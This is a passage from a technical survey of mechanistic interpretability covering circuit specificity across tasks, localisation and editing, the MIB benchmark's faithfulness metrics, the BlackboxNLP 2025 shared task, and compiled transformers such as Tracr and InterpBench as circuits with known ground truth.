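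Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how models continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. In GPT-2 small, ablating any one of four heads reduced the circuit's logit difference by 28–79% on all three tasks. One of the four detects repeated tokens in general, and Lan and colleagues concluded that it is not specific to continuing sequences. It probably matters here because the prompts repeat phrases such as "born in".

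Lan and colleagues zero-ablated sets of about 80 to 90 heads in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the heads for any of the three tasks broke 96–100% of sequences that count up by one, but also 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads broke 3% of the sequences and 20–33% of the arithmetic problems. They take this as evidence that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. The random control shows that the damage is not just due to losing that many heads. But the model might need these particular heads for almost everything, and testing that would require a task that involves neither numbers nor order.

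In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model of 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps some individual activations and replaces the others with averages. The copy circuit's faithfulness on the swap task was 0.64 over all output tokens, but 0.01 on the tokens where the two operations require different outputs. Most of the apparent transfer therefore came from output tokens that are the same in both tasks. Overlap between circuits was also a poor guide to their function, since the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more activations than most pairs did but performed worse across tasks than other circuits.

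Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing a string could solve "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but their union solved it 78% of the time. This suggests that circuits can be composed. However, a union keeps more of the model than either circuit alone, and the larger size may have helped. The largest of the ten circuits, which retained 39% of activations, did well on every task with two input strings.

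More recent work still infers a shared mechanism from component overlap and cross-task faithfulness. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein language models, the circuit for approximate repeats contains most of the components used for two kinds of exact repeat and also performs well on both exact-repeat tasks. All three tasks involve detecting repeats, so the comparison cannot show whether the model also needs the shared components for unrelated tasks.

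### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani designed their experiments to distinguish a shared algorithm from general machinery. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, all with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks, then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

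They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both rely on gradients, but RelP changes how the gradients pass back through the network, for example by treating the attention weights as constants.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, the 10% of components with the highest scores form that example's circuit, C_i. The task circuit, S_P, consists of the components that appear in at least P% of the example circuits. Li and Subramani measure consistency as

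Reuse@P = average over examples of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

If one example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 21/24 = 0.875. The main results use P = 50%.

Components can recur without being important, so Li and Subramani zero-ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Removing a tenth of a network would do some damage whichever components went. They therefore compared the circuit with a size-matched random control, which is a random set of the same size drawn from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Their two measures are

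necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

specificity gap = drop on a task from ablating its own circuit − average drop on that task from ablating each other task's circuit

The following invented numbers show how a circuit can pass the first test and fail the second.

| Ablated components | Addition accuracy | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
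| None | 100% | 100% |
| Addition circuit | 10% | 40% |
| IOI circuit | 14% | 36% |
| Random set matched to the addition circuit | 70% | not needed |
| Random set matched to the IOI circuit | not needed | 80% |

The addition circuit has a necessity of (70 − 10)/100 = 0.60, and the IOI circuit has a necessity of (80 − 36)/100 = 0.44, so both matter more than random components. But ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 90 points, and ablating the IOI circuit lowers addition accuracy by 86, so the specificity gap for addition is only 4 points. The gap for IOI is also 4 points (64 − 60).

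### Results for components, neurons and features

Li and Subramani's averages across tasks and models follow the same pattern for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but neuron circuits show nearly the opposite pattern.

| Parts of the circuit | Attribution method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
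| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation raised the gaps slightly, to 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The gaps were still much larger for neurons than for components.

The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits that large must share at least 22 blocks, which almost guarantees a small specificity gap. Only about two blocks are left for the random control, so it cannot match the circuit's composition. With RelP, the two Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points, so the conclusion for Gemma depends on the attribution method.

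The Llama and Qwen models provide a better test. Their EAP-IG circuits include many heads, and the circuits for two tasks share a little under half of their combined components. These circuits were clearly necessary, with scores of 0.49 to 0.69, yet their average specificity gaps were between −0.6 and 2.7 points. However, the gap also shrinks when both ablations leave the model unable to do the task at all. When Li and Subramani used only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

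High reuse also does not show that a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

Neuron circuits are more specific partly because they are smaller relative to the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit contained 2,242 of the 239,616 MLP neurons, or about 1%, while the component circuits contained about 10% of the components. Increasing the share of top-scoring neurons in each example's circuit from 10% to 30% reduced the EAP-IG gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

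For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components in both circuits and those in only one, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of addition accuracy but only 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. A component-level circuit can therefore contain task-specific parts even when the circuit as a whole is not specific.

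Li and Subramani tested circuits made of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and found that they behaved much like neuron circuits. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the full model's accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for feature circuits and 9.4% for neuron circuits, and addition accounted for most of that difference. Feature circuits used about a tenth as many units.

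The IOI task shows why low reuse is a problem. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features instead reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next.

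Other work also finds that specificity varies by task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated groups of SAE features that represent facts about countries, and accuracy on other tasks mostly stayed at or near 100%. Ablating the groups for changing a verb's form reduced accuracy on every task, to as low as 62–73%. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the effect of matched ablations on a combined task with their effect on the two simpler tasks it was built from, and found that this selectivity differed between tasks.

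### Shared components and separate connections

These results seem to conflict with those of Rai and colleagues, who found that the circuits for addition and entity binding were nearly useless on each other's tasks. One way to express such a result is the normalised score in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026):

F(A,B) / F(A,A)

where F(A,B) is the faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A. For Rai and colleagues' entity-binding circuit on addition, this is 0.12/0.92 = 0.13, so it recovers only 13% as much of the behaviour as the addition circuit does.

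The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ. Rai and colleagues kept one task's circuit and ablated everything else, so the circuit could fail on the other task if it lacked even a few connections that task needs. Li and Subramani removed the circuit, so damage to shared components was enough to impair both tasks. Two circuits that share many components, but each have a few essential ones of their own, would give both results. Rai and colleagues also selected edges rather than whole components, and two tasks can use the same MLP block through different edges.

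In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found a common core of 17 components that were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent about 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when they are doing little. Another mostly attended to the words of the prompt, especially the digits in addition problems and the names in IOI. These roles look general rather than specific to one algorithm, although attention patterns alone do not show what the heads do.

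Li and Subramani argue that common components need not mean a common algorithm, which weakens any argument based on overlap alone. But Merullo and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their comparison, so MLP blocks that every task needs cannot explain the 78% overlap they found. They also note that in GPT-2 small, a previously identified circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Together with the change they produced in the mover heads, this makes it fairly plausible that IOI and Colored Objects share a mechanism.

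### Two attribution methods, two circuits

The choice of attribution method can affect a component circuit more than the choice of task does. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example averaged only 0.36.

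EAP-IG selected more MLP blocks and more components from early layers, while RelP circuits lay later in the network. A study that uses only EAP-IG could therefore find that two tasks share most of their components partly because the method favours the same MLP blocks each time. By contrast, neuron-level circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, apart from those for the two ARC sets, while the two methods' neuron-level circuits for the same task had a similarity of 0.16.

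Li and Subramani's main contrast between components and neurons held under both methods, which makes it more credible than any claim about which parts belong to a particular circuit. However, overlap figures from different methods are hard to compare.

### Reuse as a possible source of generalisation

Li and Subramani point out that treating low specificity as a failure assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. Training may instead favour a limited set of reusable operations, such as retrieving a word from the prompt or linking an object to its property. A model could then handle an unfamiliar task by reusing those operations. On this view, the components that circuits share are worth studying in their own right.

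This is a reasonable hypothesis, but low specificity is not direct evidence for it. An MLP block would also matter for all six tasks if every later layer relied on how it adjusts activations, even if it performed no reusable reasoning step. Stronger evidence would come from identifying an operation in one task, predicting its effect on another, and intervening to check the prediction, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads.

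### Localisation and editing

Some methods edit a model by changing the weights of a component that seems responsible for a behaviour. If the component has low specificity, meaning that many tasks need it, changing it may damage those tasks too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studied a related problem, how to remove some knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. With the data held fixed, models with more disentangled representations had a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining under each of the three unlearning algorithms. Li and Subramani note that their own results apply less directly to methods that alter one direction in activation space, since these leave the rest of the component unchanged.

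In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether localising a behaviour identifies the best place to edit it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and located each fact with causal tracing. This kind of activation patching adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a new, false answer.

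If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because edits at every layer tested except the last achieved, on average, more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

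Hase and colleagues also tried an editing problem that closely matched causal tracing, in which the edit had to recover the correct answer from the noisy input. Tracing effects were related to editing success on this problem, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a model computes a behaviour. They began with the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where probes best distinguished true from false answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually did little. But when the researchers optimised the edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.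 Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but doesn't show that the model normally computes the behaviour there.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was 0.98. In another, Dream, it was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had fallen. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits are more robust when they target the components that look up a fact. Causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select the components that extract the fact for the output instead.

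To judge such claims, researchers need to know where the model stores a fact. They cannot rely on another attribution method to tell them, because that would only measure whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers can check how precisely an unlearning method targets it.

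## Benchmarks that run the same method on many tasks and models

Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods can return very different circuits for the same task, so researchers need a way to compare methods. A benchmark runs each method from scratch on a fixed set of tasks and models and scores every result the same way. The circuits do not have to work on other tasks, as long as each is faithful on its own task.

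### The design of MIB

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to run the same methods on many tasks and models. It has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal-variable track compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem.

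The benchmark has four main tasks. Two, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, were already standard in the field. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, MCQA and ARC, because few interpretability researchers had studied them. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the prompt contains the answer. ARC requires some knowledge of science. These less familiar tasks help test whether a method works beyond the examples its developers had in mind. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

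The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, from InterpBench, is a small transformer with a known IOI circuit. MIB uses a language model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. The circuit results cover 11 combinations of task and language model, with GPT-2 small only on IOI and Llama on every task.

Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual input, so no method can benefit from an easier counterfactual. MIB also splits the data for each task into four parts. Researchers find circuits on the training set, tune their methods on the validation set and check the results on a public test set. The fourth part is a private test set, used to score circuits that researchers upload to a leaderboard. The private IOI set uses names and objects that are absent from the public training and test sets, which makes it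 a modest test of transfer to new words.

The tasks have very different numbers of examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 10,000 training examples and 1,000 private test examples for IOI, but only 110 training and 50 private test examples for MCQA. With 50 test questions, one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points.

### CPR and CMD

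MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, because which of two methods does better can depend on the size chosen. One method may find the few most important edges first, while the other does better only once the circuit is large. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a method that selects whole components reaches each size limit quickly.

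The faithfulness scores form a curve, which MIB summarises in two ways. If C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges and f is faithfulness, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice, both are sums over the measured circuit sizes. The following invented scores show how the sums work.

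| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Let each score stand for all the sizes between the previous row and its own. The four intervals then have widths of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For method A,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.04

CMD = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.14

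The same sums for method B give a CPR of 0.98 and a CMD of 0.02. Method A has the better CPR but the worse CMD because of its score of 1.3, which means its circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit. The excess improves CPR but worsens CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

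For any series of circuits, CMD is at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, so the two scores must come from different circuits. A researcher can build both sets of circuits from the same attribution scores by keeping the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. A method that scores well on both metrics has therefore not necessarily found one circuit that is good in both respects.

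Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that both measures give too much weight to large circuits. Going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, although nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by 50%. In the example above, half of the total comes from the last interval, where the two methods are identical. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead put circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which favours methods that find the important parts early.

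### Circuit results across tasks and models

Random rankings have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 on the language models. A method would have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half of the edges and then improved steadily to 1. The table gives CPR on the private test sets for four of the methods that Arad and colleagues compare. EAP is simple edge attribution patching. One form of EAP-IG averages the gradient over changes in the input embeddings, and the other averages it over changes in the activations. NAP-IG scores whole components instead of edges.

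| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG (inputs) | EAP-IG (activations) | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Gemma | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
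| MCQA, Llama | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

EAP-IG on inputs is first or tied for first among these four methods in eight of the 11 rows, which is good evidence that its success is not limited to IOI. The ranking of the other three varies much more. NAP-IG is the best of the four on MCQA in Llama, but on ARC in the same model it scores about as well as a random ranking would, even though the answer in both tasks is the letter of the correct option.

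The results are different with CMD. On IOI and arithmetic in Llama, EAP and both forms of EAP-IG all score 0.00 or 0.01, so these settings are too easy to separate them. On ARC Challenge in Llama, EAP is the simplest of the three methods and does best, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG on activations. The ablation used to compute the attribution scores can also matter more than the method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations but 0.29 with mean activations.

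Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains a set of on/off weights for the edges, generally perform best at finding circuits. The tables support this claim about families of methods, but they do not show one ranking that holds on every task.

### Testing a causal variable by interchange intervention

The causal-variable track starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For two-digit addition, one step might be to add the last digits and pass on a carry of 0 or 1. To locate the carry in a model, a method has to choose a location, such as the residual stream at one layer and token position. It also has to choose a featurisation, which is an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector at that location as a list of features, and then pick the features that hold the carry. The test is an interchange intervention:

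1. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt, such as 17 + 26, and save the chosen features.
2. Run it on the base prompt, 13 + 25, but replace the chosen features with the saved ones, convert the result back into an activation vector and let the later layers recompute.
3. Compare the output with the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

The base prompt has no carry, so its normal answer is 38. With the carry from 17 + 26, the answer should be 48. If the model outputs 43, the sum of 17 and 26, the intervention has transferred the whole answer, not only the carry. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs that give the predicted answer. This is stricter than checking whether patching changes the output, because the new answer has to match the prediction exactly.

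Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the featurisation. It rotates the activation space so that the variable lies along a few of the new axes, and swaps only those. If R is the rotation matrix and P keeps the chosen axes and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_counterfactual]

Suppose a location has two neurons, with values (1, 3) on the base prompt and (5, 1) on the counterfactual, and the variable corresponds to their sum. Swapping either neuron alone would also change their difference. DAS can learn to replace the base prompt's sum with the counterfactual's and keep the base prompt's difference, which gives (2, 4). Training adjusts R so that the interventions produce the predicted answers as often as possible, while the language model stays fixed.

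The other methods keep existing features and train a mask that selects which to swap. The features may be single neurons (here, single entries of the activation vector), principal components or SAE features. A simple baseline swaps the whole vector. Arad and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on SAE features | Whole vector |
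|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Continent of a city | Llama | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | Gemma | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Country of a city | Llama | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | Gemma | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Language of a city | Llama | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carry in addition | Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
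| Position of the MCQA answer | Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the MCQA answer | Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| MCQA answer token | Gemma | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| MCQA answer token | Llama | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |

The ranking is much more stable here than in the circuit track. DAS leads in 11 of the 12 rows and also on both MCQA variables in Qwen. The exception is the carry in Gemma, where no method does much better than swapping the whole vector. Either none of them can isolate the carry, or Gemma does not add the way the hypothesis assumes.

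SAE features did worse than neurons in all 12 rows, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. At each method's best layer, SAE features did better in three rows, by one point each time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it trains its features on the variable in question. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, because both masks select from existing features.

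For the MCQA answer token, swapping the whole vector at the best layer succeeds 100% of the time in both Gemma and Llama, without any featurisation. A high best-layer score therefore shows that the location is right, but not that a method can separate the variable from other information stored there.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held an open competition based on MIB. Arad and colleagues received eight circuit methods from three teams and two featurisers from a fourth.

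Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel version averages the scores of three kinds of edge attribution patching. The sequential version uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs, although patching every edge exactly had already reached 2.30. The gains in Qwen were smaller, from 1.63 to 1.88 on IOI and from 1.16 to 1.19 on MCQA. Because these values are all above 1, a higher CPR does not mean the circuit matches the model more closely. By CMD, the hybrid only matched EAP-IG on IOI but improved on MCQA, from 0.08 to 0.04.

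A second team, Nikankin and colleagues, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they select edges. They noticed that some edges get a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. Their method recomputes the scores on many resamples of the training data and drops edges whose sign is unstable. It then reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges, fills the rest by absolute score, and assembles the circuit with an optimisation program instead of adding edges greedily. These changes improved CMD slightly in some settings, such as from 0.03 to 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On MCQA in Llama, however, the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP.

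The performance of the third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, varied even more between models, with a CMD on IOI of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen. Many cells in the results table are also empty. The ensembles covered only three of the 11 settings, none with Gemma or Llama, so the competition gives little evidence that their gains extend to larger models. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner and did not compare running times.

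In the causal-variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS. One version passes the features through a small MLP during training, and the other uses only a tanh function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The tanh version scored 84%, 70% and 72% on the three city variables in Llama, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. It did not help with the carry, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. The MLP version did about as well as the tanh version.

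Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featuriser can find almost any variable, even one the model does not use. The featuriser may be computing the variable itself. High held-out accuracy does not rule this out, because a featuriser that has learned to compute the carry in addition would also compute it for new sums. More flexible probes raise the same problem.

### Methods and challenges since 2025

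The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and later papers have used the benchmark's scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on the five MIB tasks in Llama, counting the two ARC sets separately. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and second-best on the other two, compared with the methods in the original MIB paper. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP's and EAP-IG's on three tasks and four model families, but takes only the IOI and MCQA prompts from MIB.

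Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that methods that score one component at a time can underrate a component when others compensate for it. When they patched only the name movers in the IOI circuit, the backup heads took over, so the name movers' measured effect was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Holding downstream heads at their original values reversed the order, to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of components together and learns which sets have the largest effect. On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method.

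JuntaLearner also won on two measures that MIB lacks. The first, "kill", is the effect of patching the circuit divided by the effect of patching every candidate component. The second measures specificity:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill)

If ablating a circuit harms performance on every task equally, the circuit's net score is zero, however faithful it is. CPR and CMD instead keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model, so they don't reveal when a circuit consists mostly of parts that every task needs.

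For its 2026 workshop, BlackboxNLP organised a reproducibility challenge that invited teams to recheck published interpretability results. One theme was whether a method works on models and tasks beyond those in the original paper. The challenge could cover far more methods than MIB, but its results will be harder to compare without common data and scores.

### Failures that an average can hide

Averaging over tasks can hide a failure on one of them. Nikankin and colleagues' method has an average CMD of 0.08 over the nine settings they entered, but its CMD on one of them, MCQA in Llama, is 0.45.

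Averages over prompts have the same problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits choose the same option as the model, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. On ARC Challenge in Gemma, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find this circuit, so their rarity cannot explain the gap. MIB's circuit results leave out Gemma on ARC Challenge because the model falls short of the 75% accuracy requirement.

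Part of the gap arises because models tend to make errors on close decisions, where a small change can flip the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues matched correct and wrong answers by how strongly the model preferred its first choice to its second. Matching reversed the gap for a 2% circuit on ARC Challenge in Llama, where agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. But on ARC Easy in Gemma, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at circuit sizes of 5% to 20%.

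The tasks are also narrow in range. In the circuit track, a model answers with one name, number or letter, and the score compares two logits at one position. A method could do well on these tasks and still fail on a computation that spans a paragraph of reasoning or several steps of planning. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the newest models date from 2024.

MIB fits each method again on every task. It does not test whether an IOI circuit also works on MCQA, or whether a featuriser trained to find the carry in "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" also finds it in a word problem. The main exception is the private IOI set, which uses new names. A high average score on MIB is therefore evidence that a method works across several tasks, not that any circuit or feature it finds also works across them.

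### Separate checks for stability and transfer in CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT is a software library meant to cover some of these gaps (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). It has six separate diagnostics instead of one score, including one for stability and one for generalisation.

The stability check repeats circuit discovery on different random samples of the same task and measures the Jaccard similarity of the circuits and the rank correlation of their scores. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG three times on each of two tasks, IOI and choosing a later year, in models from six families. The average Jaccard similarity was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all 12 cases. However, the circuits were large, which raises the similarity expected by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B they kept 371 of 528 components, and two random sets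 of that size would have a similarity of about 0.54. The observed values for that model, 0.83 and 0.80, are still clearly above that level. Bayat Makou and colleagues found much lower similarity between repeated searches, but they compared edges and used ACDC.

The same experiments show why MIB is limited by using only one type of ablation. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit recovered all of the behaviour when Seth and colleagues patched the other components with counterfactual activations, but only 24% when they set those components to zero.

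For generalisation, CircuitKIT takes a circuit found on one task and tests it, unchanged, on a related one. It pairs IOI with a version in which the context has two sentences, and questions about cybersecurity with questions about biology. The transfer score is

T = F_target / F_source

where F is the circuit's faithfulness on each task. A circuit that scores 0.9 on the source and 0.6 on the target has a transfer score of 0.67. This is the kind of test that MIB lacks, but none of the seven studies that Seth and colleagues present uses it.

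The ratio is also hard to interpret on its own. A circuit that scores 0.3 on both tasks gets a perfect ratio of 1.0, although it explains neither. A low ratio is ambiguous too, unless researchers compare the circuit with one found on the target task, as Rai and colleagues do.

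## Whether the faithfulness score picks the right circuit

Benchmarks such as MIB rank methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they return. This assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better account of what the model does, and checking that assumption requires a model whose mechanism is already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established way exists to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. Researchers therefore choose a mechanism first and then build a network that implements it.

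### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. A select-aggregate operation chooses positions and averages their values, like an attention head.

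Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the first operation marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
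3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Convert the result into weight matrices.

In the compiled network, the first MLP block produces the marks and a head in the second layer averages them. The remaining attention layer and MLP block do nothing.

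Compiled weights look very different from trained ones because most are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream, and the example above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a network compiled from a program for sorting numbers, its mechanism changed. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate dimension for each position. Correct answers therefore don't guarantee that a compressed network still follows its program.

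### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, obtain more natural weights by training a new network while constraining its internal computation. Their collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They pair each component of the compiled network with a component of the new one, which also has spare heads that should not affect the answer. Training minimises

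L = L_behaviour + L_match + w · L_strict

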